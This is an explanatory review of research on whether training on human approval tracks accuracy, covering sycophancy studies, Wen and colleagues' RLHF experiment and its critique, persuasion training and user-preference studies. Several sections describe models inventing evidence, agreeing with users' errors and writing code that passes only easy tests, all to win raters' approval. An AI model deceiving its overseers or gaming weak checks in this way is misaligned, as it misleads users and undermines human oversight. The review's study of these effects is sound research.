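*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to raters who can see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a proof that is too hard for them. It describes an earlier experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping, and train the robot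 to grasp.

This works only if the raters' beliefs vary enough. Suppose raters believe that an answer is accurate if and only if it has references. They would give the same feedback whether they cared about accuracy or about references, so collecting more feedback wouldn't show which they wanted. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to help represent what raters believe, but leave testing this to future work.

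### When being right is the easiest way to win approval

Training on approval can also make a model more accurate. In the two-style example, the reward model could detect only style. Suppose it could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as the raters do, which real reward models may not manage. It would then score polished right answers highest, because raters accept 90% of them, followed by plain right answers (80%), polished wrong ones (70%) and plain wrong ones (20%). A model that could always give polished right answers would score highest by doing so, and reader accuracy would rise to 90%.

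What a model learns therefore depends partly on which changes are easy for it to make. Correcting a plain wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance by 60 percentage points, and polishing it without correcting it raises the chance by 50. If the model can work out the right answer, approval rewards it for doing so. If the question is too hard, the model can gain approval only by polishing. Once an answer is polished, correcting it adds only 20 points, a third of the gain from correcting a plain answer. Polished answers would leave readers more accurate than the plain ones did only if more than 83% of the polished answers were right.

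Shapira and colleagues work out when training will make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If training changes the model only slightly, this happens when agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The kind of reply that raters usually prefer may not have the higher average, because the Bradley-Terry model gives extra weight to lopsided choices. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in each of nine pairs, but 99% prefer the correction in a tenth. Correcting replies will still earn a slightly higher average reward. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

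The researchers also scored replies to questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement with the error more common on those questions and less common on questions where the corrections scored higher.

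So training with the same reward model can make a model's answers more accurate on one question and less accurate on another. Wen and colleagues tested which of these happens when people have only a few minutes to check difficult answers.

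## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They asked people to check outputs from language models before and after RLHF, and counted an output as approved if the person judged it correct. The models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They released the work in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

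Other researchers had already built misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive its readers or training it to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models would also produce misleading outputs when nobody intended them to, which they called "U-sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). They described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Critics later found that it had some unusual features, and the two sides still disagree about how much those features matter.

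### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it, so guessing would be right half the time. The team first trained Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments.

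The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. For this task, the team started with DeepSeek-Coder, a model specialised in code, and first trained it on 2,148 sample solutions.

For the reading task, the researchers compared two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 verdicts on answers and arguments, given by judges in an earlier debate experiment. The general one learned from 38,716 preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one.

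The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they used an automatic check that imitated how people judged programs. Participants in a pilot study had mostly done this by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, counting a test as easy if many of the starting model's programs passed it. Passing this check correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than passing the full set of tests did (0.49).

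Only the general reward model learned from the kind of label that developers usually collect. The programming setup used no human labels in the reinforcement learning stage. It shows what happens when a model trains against a check about as weak as the one people carry out.

### Who checked the answers

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing website. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each participant had three minutes per question and could search the full passage. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program. The interface blocked copying so the students couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT.

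The team first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and gave each ten practice items. It then dropped people who did badly, including readers who agreed with whatever the model argued and programmers whose explanations looked machine-written. Those who stayed were probably more careful than many people who rate outputs for a living.

Participants judged answers on the five-step confidence scale, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The programming task's incentive to claim certainty was the same before and after RLHF, so it is unlikely to explain a change in approval.

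Each setup covered 250 questions. Both versions of the model were right on 100, both were wrong on 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers weighted the results to reflect how often each of these cases naturally occurs. Participants never judged the same question twice and didn't know which version had written an output.

### More approval and more mistakes

Approval rose in all three setups, but correctness improved only slightly or fell. Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points with the general reward model. People also made more mistakes, as the table shows.

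| Setup | Approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reader accuracy is 100% minus the error rate. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

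In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that false positives rose by "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming, both of which are percentage points. In both cases, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often than before. The reading figure comes from the task-specific reward; with the general reward, the rise was 23.5 points.

With the task-specific reward, reader accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%. Each question had only two options, so readers did worse than chance even though they could read the passage. With the general reward, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%, barely above chance. Nobody answered the questions without a model's argument, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the arguments helped or harmed readers before RLHF.

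The published figures also give some idea of whether people became worse at judging or just readier to say yes. Accepting a wrong output adds equally to approval and to the error rate, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the correct outputs:

approval − error rate = c(2T − 1)

where c is the share of outputs that are correct and T is the share of correct outputs that people accept. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. If correctness stayed about the same, people must have accepted correct programs about as often as before, and nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong ones.

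With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and people's error rate by 15.6. If about half the answers were correct throughout, acceptance of correct answers must have fallen by roughly ten points. With the general reward, it seems to have risen slightly, by two or three points. These figures suggest that people became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to approve. Greater willingness alone would have clearly raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers.

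After the model was trained with RLHF, people in the reading task marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suspect this is because the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### Could careless participants explain it?

A few gullible participants could have produced a rise like this, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions of the model. The error rate was higher after RLHF for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% of readers with the general reward and nine of the ten programmers. The average increase was statistically significant in each setup, with a p-value of 0.003 for both reader setups and 0.049 for the programmers. The programming result only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes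 from a small sample.

Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain why people made more mistakes. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

The false positive rates are based on about 100 questions per setup. If each answer received one verdict, the standard error of the difference between the two versions would be about seven percentage points, so chance in choosing the questions is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. But each setup compared the starting model with only one trained model, and a second training run might have produced a different result.

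### How wrong answers got past people

In the reading task, the model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was easier to dismiss before. Participants described some of the starting model's evidence as nonsense or pointed out that it supported the other option. In one example, on a question about the effects of making research articles free to read, the trained model backed the wrong answer with economic statistics laid out as quotations, and the participant cited them in agreeing. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who looked them up.

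The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards, it usually defended the same option throughout, and its reasoning had subtler flaws, such as claiming without good grounds that one event caused another.

In the programming task, wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test a participant tried. Wen and colleagues found that some wrong programs written after RLHF passed all three to five of a participant's tests, though the model had never seen those tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests, which were the kind participants wrote.

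The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on testing. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure let the participant find the mistake. The one written after training passed only 26.8% but was accepted as correct. The trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that participants looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

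Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the RLHF model. They concluded that methods that work on intentionally misleading models may not work on unintentionally misleading ones. But if a model hasn't learned the right answer, its internal activity may not mark its answer as wrong, so the detector's failure isn't strong evidence about deception.

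### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness, to check whether reinforcement learning makes answers misleading regardless of what is rewarded. The model earned the reward only for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the difference, since the training method was otherwise the same.

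The result also shows that a model can become more accurate with little or no increase in approval, so a developer who compared these models by approval could have missed the improvement. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and many people answered "unsure", which counted as not approving. In the programming task, there was no separate argument, and people became more confident and better calibrated.

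### What the models could see

The main challenge to the experiment came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on it by studying what happens when AI feedback replaces human feedback. They reran the training code and posted their findings on an online forum in December 2025 as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* A version also appeared in the blog post track of ICLR 2026.

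At first they got the same result as Wen and colleagues. With the general reward model, the reward went up during training while correctness went slightly down. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, to about 98% of the questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published was also heavily skewed toward one letter, choosing B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause in the code and found that it cut each passage off after 482 tokens. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the model typically received less than a tenth of the text. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that.

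They then gave GPT-4o, a much stronger model, the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. The answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this check, since it chose the right option 95% and 92% of the time when it had the full story. But the instructions set a strict standard by asking whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, and an opening page can make one option more likely without doing that.

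Both reward models had even less information during reinforcement learning, when they scored an answer and its argument without any of the story. The task-specific one had also lacked the story when it was trained on human verdicts. Without the story, a reward model can't check a quotation, but it can learn which arguments sound like the ones people accepted, and perhaps which answers look likely from their wording alone.

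The language model was therefore trained against a reward model that couldn't check the answer, and it usually couldn't find the answer itself. Its main remaining way to earn a higher reward was to argue better. Chandna and colleagues consider these serious bugs that a developer would try to remove, and they expect that the bugs exaggerated the effect.

The programming setup had a milder form of the problem. It cut short roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The limit might have encouraged dense code, and a model that saw only part of a description might have written complicated code to cover conditions it couldn't see. Both would make programs harder for people to check. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect in programming.

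### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story to see what difference the missing text had made. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which can take in about 128,000 tokens. They also had it reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had to answer first and then justify its choice.

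Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Reward and correctness now rose together. The trained model divided its answers fairly evenly between A and B.

Several things had changed at once, so they ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They kept the new model and the new instructions but cut the stories and again withheld them from the reward model. Correctness stayed close to chance, so nearly all of the improvement seems to depend on access to the story.

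However, reward didn't rise at the expense of correctness in this run either, even though the text was missing again. The newer model or the instructions must have removed that pattern, but the researchers didn't test which. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing text. A more cautious reading is that the original result was fragile, because it disappeared after changes that shouldn't matter much if ordinary RLHF reliably produces it.

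A flat score doesn't show that a model has stopped misleading people, either. In the original experiment, correctness fell by only 1.8 points, but people accepted many more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers in the repaired run or the ablation had become more convincing. They also tested only one of the three setups, explaining that each run took about three days on eight expensive processors and that they could do only one at a time.

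The repaired run restored the missing text and also changed the instructions. The language model was told that a checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not. The reward model was told to distrust quotations that failed the check and to decide whether the chosen answer was correct. These are sensible ways to build a reward, but they make it more like an informed judgment than a hurried person's approval. The run shows that training can make a model more accurate when the scorer has the evidence, while Wen and colleagues were worried about scorers who can't make full use of it.

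### The authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues sent their findings to the original team and printed the reply in the forum version. Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in their reward models were part of the design. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to have a problem so that they can study it. They hadn't instructed the model to deceive people, given it examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving them. They therefore consider the deception unintended, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

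They also defended the setup as realistic. A person with a few minutes can't check a long article, and a reward model without the article is similarly limited. Common training software also shortens long inputs. The leading AI companies can afford to train on long texts, but many others can't.

People do often rate answers without opening the source, so the point about hurried people has some merit. But the participants in this experiment could search the passage, so a reward model without access to it was in a worse position to judge answers than they were. The judges in the earlier debate experiment, whose verdicts the team reused, hadn't read the whole story either, but they could see which quotations were genuine.

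The claim that the flaws were part of the design is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which presents its methods as standard and doesn't discuss the missing text. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the language model, which did receive part of the story, so readers would probably have taken the table as shorthand. A model organism can be very informative about how a problem works, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the problem arises in ordinary training. Readers of the paper had good reason to think they were learning about ordinary training.

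### Misled readers and ordinary training

The missing text affected how Wen and colleagues trained their models, but not what the participants saw. Participants had the full passage and a few minutes to check it, didn't know which version of the model had written the argument, and earned more for being right. They still accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers after the models had learned to make their arguments plausible, compared with 41–47% before. The critique therefore doesn't invalidate the result as a measurement of how these texts affected these readers.

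The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments has much weaker support. In the reading task, the model rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers. Once both had the story, the model became more accurate, as one would expect when being right is the easiest way to win approval. Chandna and colleagues think that training on approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users. But they dispute that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on labels from paid raters.

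Their criticism applies less to the programming result, because about two-thirds of the descriptions were complete. However, the experiment involved ten students, and its reward only imitated human verdicts. The result probably applies best when a developer rewards programs for passing a few easy tests and people then check the programs in much the same way.

The original conditions may also be less artificial for hard questions than for QuALITY. GPT-4o could answer more than 90% of the QuALITY questions when it had the stories, so a model that strong would seldom need to bluff on them. But every model has some questions it can't answer, and on some of those, raters can't tell that its answer is wrong. On those questions, the model is in much the same position as a small model with a tenth of the story, and the repaired run doesn't show what training would do.

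The rise to 72% also doesn't guarantee that readers of the repaired model would be more accurate. Suppose they accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, as people did with the original trained model. They would then be right more often than the original readers were before RLHF (59.2%) only if they also accepted more than about 71% of its correct answers. They may well do so, since correct answers are easier to support with real quotations. A study could check this with a few dozen readers and the same three-minute test, but nobody seems to have published one.

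Two later studies found related effects in what models write. In one, Liang and colleagues compared a model's outputs before and after RLHF on three sets of prompts. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which they report as a 48% increase. On one set, Marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering all became more common. This supports the idea that training can increase both satisfaction and misleading language, but the study didn't measure whether readers ended up with false beliefs.

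*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model only for persuading a receiver. Another AI model checked its messages for 11 misleading strategies. In a 4-billion-parameter model, false information and misrepresentation became much more common, especially when the receiver was harder to persuade. Persuasion was the explicit goal of this training, whereas in RLHF it is at most a side effect. The finding makes it more plausible that a model will make false claims when persuasion is rewarded and honest arguments aren't enough, but it doesn't show how often ordinary approval labels create that situation.

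## Do people prefer the help that leads them to the right answer?

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers. People also ask assistants for help with tasks they will finish themselves, such as doing a calculation, writing a program or learning a list of words. When they choose between two pieces of help, they are mostly predicting how well they would do with each.

### Choosing a plan, then following one

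Balepur and colleagues tested such predictions in their experiment with step-by-step plans, which involved 126 people, 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions. Each trivia question required several facts in a row, such as who a certain singer's spouse is, which country the spouse is a citizen of, and how many stars are on that country's flag. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan, then checked them all twice and corrected faulty ones.

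For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans, averaging about three steps each. The researchers told the models to make the plans different, accurate and quick to follow, and not to reveal the answer or any intermediate result.

Participants picked a plan or called it a tie, and the website then showed them a randomly chosen plan, one step at a time. They could keep trying until their three minutes ran out, but only a correct first answer counted towards accuracy. The third of participants who didn't compare the plans first did about as well as the others, so choosing probably didn't affect how people performed.

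Participants received course credit or $1 per question, and the twelve fastest and most accurate earned an extra $50. This gave them a reason to solve the questions well, but less reason to choose carefully between plans, since their choice didn't affect which plan they got. People who label training data are usually in a similar position.

### Separating the plan from the person

A plan can look good just because skilled people happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard an exam question is and how able each candidate is. Here each "exam question" is a question combined with one of its plans. The chance that a person gets it right first time is

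P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

Suppose γ is 1, skilled people have a θ of 1 and weaker people have a θ of −1. Plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and plan B has a difficulty of 0. Skilled people then succeed 62% of the time with A and 73% with B, while weaker people succeed 18% and 27% of the time, so plan B is better for both groups. But if five skilled and two weaker people happen to get A, and two skilled and five weaker people get B, the expected success rates are 50% for A and 40% for B. The model can correct for this because it also estimates each person's skill from their results on other questions.

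A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty to predict how long a correct answer takes. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference in β comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower β counts as more helpful. This measure combines accuracy with speed, but Balepur and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion using accuracy alone, time alone or simple averages.

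### Little better than guessing

The table shows how often each way of choosing a plan picked the one that helped users more. A tie counts as half a success.

| How the plan was chosen | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Most users preferred it | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o predicted that it would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| A reward model scored it higher (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
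| A GPT-4o agent did better with it | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Someone guessing on 150 questions would usually score between 42% and 58%, so users' preferences weren't clearly better than guessing in either subject. Across both subjects, users picked the more helpful plan 53.8% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models are better at predicting what people prefer than what helps them. This was true of all six reward models in trivia but only two in maths, where two others predicted helpfulness better and two predicted both equally well.

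The agent in the last row is a program that followed the plans by itself, using a calculator or web search. The reward models picked the plan that worked better for the agent only 35–43% of the time, so a developer would have done better choosing its plans at random. Noise would pull these scores towards 50%, not below it. In trivia, part of the reason may be that the models tended to prefer plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer.

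A majority preference can also hide differences between people, since details that one person needs may only slow another down. The researchers compared people who happened to get the plan they had preferred with people who got the other one. Both groups were about equally fast and accurate, so matching plans to each person's stated preference wouldn't have helped much either.

### Short plans and familiar methods

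Users preferred plans with fewer steps. In maths they also preferred plans that repeated wording from step to step, and in trivia they preferred plans that reused words from the question. Together with sentence length and readability, these features explained about 12% of the variation in preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and about 5% in trivia.

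In trivia, however, plans with fewer and shorter steps did help people more, so brevity wasn't always a misleading cue. Noise in the measure of helpfulness would also make helpfulness harder to predict from any feature.

In one maths question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. The task is to work out how many three-point shots she averages per game.

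One plan uses totals. She scored 60 points from free throws and 150 from two-point shots, which leaves 135 of her 345 points. That makes 45 three-point shots, or three per game. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 games to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots leaves 9, which is also three three-point shots per game.

Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used the second. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the more familiar method. The first plan involves larger numbers, and it is easy to forget to divide by three. The paper's calculation gives the result of the subtraction as 45, which is the number of shots, not points.

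Other flaws would have been nearly impossible to see in advance. One question was about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the right answer.

These examples come from the 129 questions on which most users preferred the less helpful plan. They show how preferences can go wrong, but not how often each cause is responsible. Most users preferred the more helpful plan on roughly 150 questions.

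The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent on the least helpful plans. In most, the plan's step was correct but the user or agent carried it out badly. One plan's step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per bracelet, and a user counted six letters instead of seven. Balepur and colleagues conclude that a correct plan isn't necessarily a helpful one. That seems right when a plan makes mistakes likely, as the basketball plan did, but someone could miscount the letters in a name with almost any plan. When only a few people try each plan, one or two such mistakes can make a good plan look bad.

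### Did the plans differ enough to matter?

With only about seven attempts per plan, one plan could easily come out ahead by chance. If two plans each lead 60% of people to the right answer, their observed success rates will still differ by about 20 percentage points on average.

Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair had clearly better results than the worse one, and take this as evidence that the plans really differed. But they used those same results to decide which plan was better, so they would have found a gap even between identical plans.

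Their other checks are inconclusive. Five runs of the statistical model rated the same plans as better, but all five used the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that new users would do better with those plans. The model also predicted accuracy well on attempts it hadn't seen, but it could have done so by learning which people were skilled and which questions were hard, without learning which plan was better.

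The agent's results suggest that some of the trivia plans probably did differ in how much they helped users. The plan that worked better for the agent also helped users more 62.7% of the time. If luck alone had decided which plan helped users more, a match this high would occur less than 1% of the time. A perfect predictor would therefore have scored at least about 63%. The evidence is weaker for maths, where the best of nine predictors reached only 60%.

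Measurement noise probably made users look worse at choosing than they were. Users agreed with the measured winner 54% of the time. If the measured winner was truly the better plan 72% of the time, as in the earlier noise-ceiling example, users picked the better plan about 59% of the time. If it was truly better only 63% of the time, they picked the better plan about 65% of the time. These are rough estimates, and because of sampling error, users may have been better or worse than this.

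This noise matters less when comparing people who got their preferred plan with people who didn't, but that comparison could still have missed a small benefit. If about two-thirds of attempts followed a choice, the margin of error was roughly five percentage points in each subject. If the plans in a pair typically differed by ten points, and people picked the better one 65% of the time, getting the preferred plan would have raised accuracy by only three points.

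The results suggest that people gained little from getting the plan they preferred, either because they chose poorly or because the plans were too similar. If people choose poorly even when one plan is much better, preference labels are a bad guide for training models to help them. If the plans were nearly equal, labels could still be useful for training on outputs that differ more. People could usually spot a blatant difference. The researchers included some pairs with a clearly incorrect plan to check that participants were paying attention, and only seven people failed either these checks or similar ones while following a plan.

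The result may also apply more to instructions than to answers. Someone judging a factual answer can look for errors in it, but these plans contained no answers. They are more like recipes or tutorials, which can also be hard to judge before trying them.

### Memory aids and programming assistants

An earlier study, *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2024), also found a gap between preferences and results. It tested memory aids on 45 students learning difficult English words. A memory aid might link "benevolent" to "benefit" by describing a kind boss who gives employees benefits. Students who got a word wrong saw one of two memory aids for it, rated it from 1 to 5, and kept studying until they got the word right. They then chose which of the two would have helped them more.

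Students chose the memory aid that led to faster learning in only 24 of 59 pairs (41%). The memory aid with the higher average rating led to faster learning in 37 of 73 pairs (51%). Neither result differs clearly from chance. A student's rating of a memory aid also barely correlated with how many attempts they needed to learn the word (−0.06).

Each pair had only 3.6 labels on average, so chance could again have hidden a real relationship. But the students' choices and ratings agreed in 68% of pairs. The students seem to have had fairly consistent tastes that had little to do with how fast they learned.

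The evidence from programming is mixed. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while others used one of seven language models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and asked them to rate the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

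Programmers liked CodeLlama-34b less than the smaller CodeLlama-7b. They accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller model's, and rated the two 3.3 and 4.2 respectively. Yet people using the larger model finished tasks faster. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task, while those using the larger model took 64 seconds less and those using the smaller one took ten seconds more.

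Participants complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow, taking about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models. These complaints were reasonable, even if the problems didn't cancel out the benefit.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people's preferences didn't track performance, but this rests largely on a comparison of two CodeLlama models. The difference in acceptance rates between the two could easily be due to chance, and so could the larger model's advantage over no AI. The evidence that the larger model beat the smaller one is stronger in the chat version, where its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 was more popular than either CodeLlama model and was associated with the largest time saving. No model led people to complete significantly more tasks than they did without AI, so the study is better evidence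 about speed than about getting the right result.

How much of the accepted code people kept was a better guide than how often they accepted suggestions, since people may accept a suggestion just to look at it more closely. They kept more of the code they accepted from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b, which matched the difference in speed.

### Quick success or lasting understanding

More recent studies have tested coding agents, which edit a user's files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended the game with help from the chatbot.

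Students with the agent built a better first version of the game in less time. But they did much worse on questions about their code and only slightly better at extending it. This small advantage seems to have come from starting with better code, since it reversed when the researchers adjusted for how well each student had done on the first task.

Students preferred the agent to the chatbot for future work, though many liked the idea of switching between them. Whether this preference was a mistake depends on what they wanted. The agent helped them finish the first task, and they knew they understood their code less well. They may have cared more about finishing quickly than about understanding the code. A preference label would record that they chose the agent, but not that they had knowingly given up some understanding.

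People can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. The experimenters later acknowledged flaws such as selection bias, and the tools have improved since. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites another study in which most participants preferred to use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, even though it improved neither their speed nor their success.

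In other studies, approval and success rose together. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compared 62 developers who used AI with 14 who didn't. The AI users completed more of every subtask and were more satisfied with their solutions, with an average satisfaction score of 3.06 against 1.57. A randomised trial at 19 universities, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning* (2026), found that AI aids designed by instructors improved learning. Students who said the aids had improved their course outnumbered those who said the opposite by 16 to 1, although fewer than half answered the survey.

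These two studies suggest that people often like AI help that works, but they compare having AI with having none. Preference labels usually compare one AI output with another, and those differences may be much smaller. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors, shows how hard such differences can be to detect. Students took part of a practice test for the GRE (a graduate admissions exam), spent an hour with a tutor and then took another test. Separately, 51 expert human tutors compared lesson plans written by the AI models.

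The experts clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others', but the researchers detected no difference in how much students learned from the 12 AI tutors they compared. Average gains ranged from 12 to 16 percentage points, each with a margin of error of two or three points. The preferences came from experts rather than students, and the experts judged only the written materials, not the conversations in which most of the teaching happened. Overall, AI tutoring raised scores by only about six points more than watching unrelated videos, so even if one tutor had been a third more effective than another, the difference would have been hard to detect.

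## Do readers' ratings of a summary show whether they understood it?

People can feel they have understood a text when they have missed its main point, so they can misjudge a summary they have just read. Judging a summary still seems easier than choosing between two plans, because readers only need to know whether they understood it and don't have to predict how well a plan will work.

### One human summary and six by GPT-4

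Guo and colleagues tested this with biomedical research. They drew 50 abstracts at random from a large collection that pairs each abstract with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt for each summary. One prompt set no particular goal, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last asked for all four.

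The readers were 150 workers without medical training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They read each summary without knowing who had written it and, with the summary still in view, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results. They then rated the summary's simplicity and coherence from 1 to 5. After it disappeared, they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it gave enough background.

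### Similar ratings, different quiz scores

Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally. The only significant difference was a lower background rating for the summaries meant to be informative. The summaries meant to be simple got the lowest simplicity ratings. But readers answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries than after reading the GPT-4 ones.

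Guo and colleagues don't state the size of this gap in their text, but their other figures give a rough idea. Readers got about 54% of the questions right overall, and with about 190 complete readings per version, a gap usually has to be around seven percentage points to be statistically significant.

The memory test showed no significant difference, and readers remembered slightly more of some GPT-4 versions. Guo and colleagues still cite the test in their discussion as evidence for the human summaries. It was also a weaker test of understanding, because they scored it by how many of the summary's words reappeared in the reader's answer.

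### Higher ratings still went with higher scores

However, across individual readings, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a quiz score 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points higher, depending on what readers rated, after accounting for differences between people and between abstracts. Simplicity ratings were the weakest predictor and faithfulness ratings the strongest.

This relationship is weak. Five points is about a seventh of what one question is worth on a three-question quiz. Quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 34 points, so the correlation between ratings and scores was about 0.1.

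Ratings and quiz scores are only weakly linked, which helps explain how both findings can be true. The seven-point gap in quiz scores between human and GPT-4 summaries is about a fifth of a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1, the expected difference in ratings is a tenth of that, or 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too small for this experiment to detect.

The two findings may also have different causes, as in the earlier example of two summary systems. Readers who have trouble with the topic can give lower ratings and get lower scores, but if a summary leaves something out, only their scores may drop.

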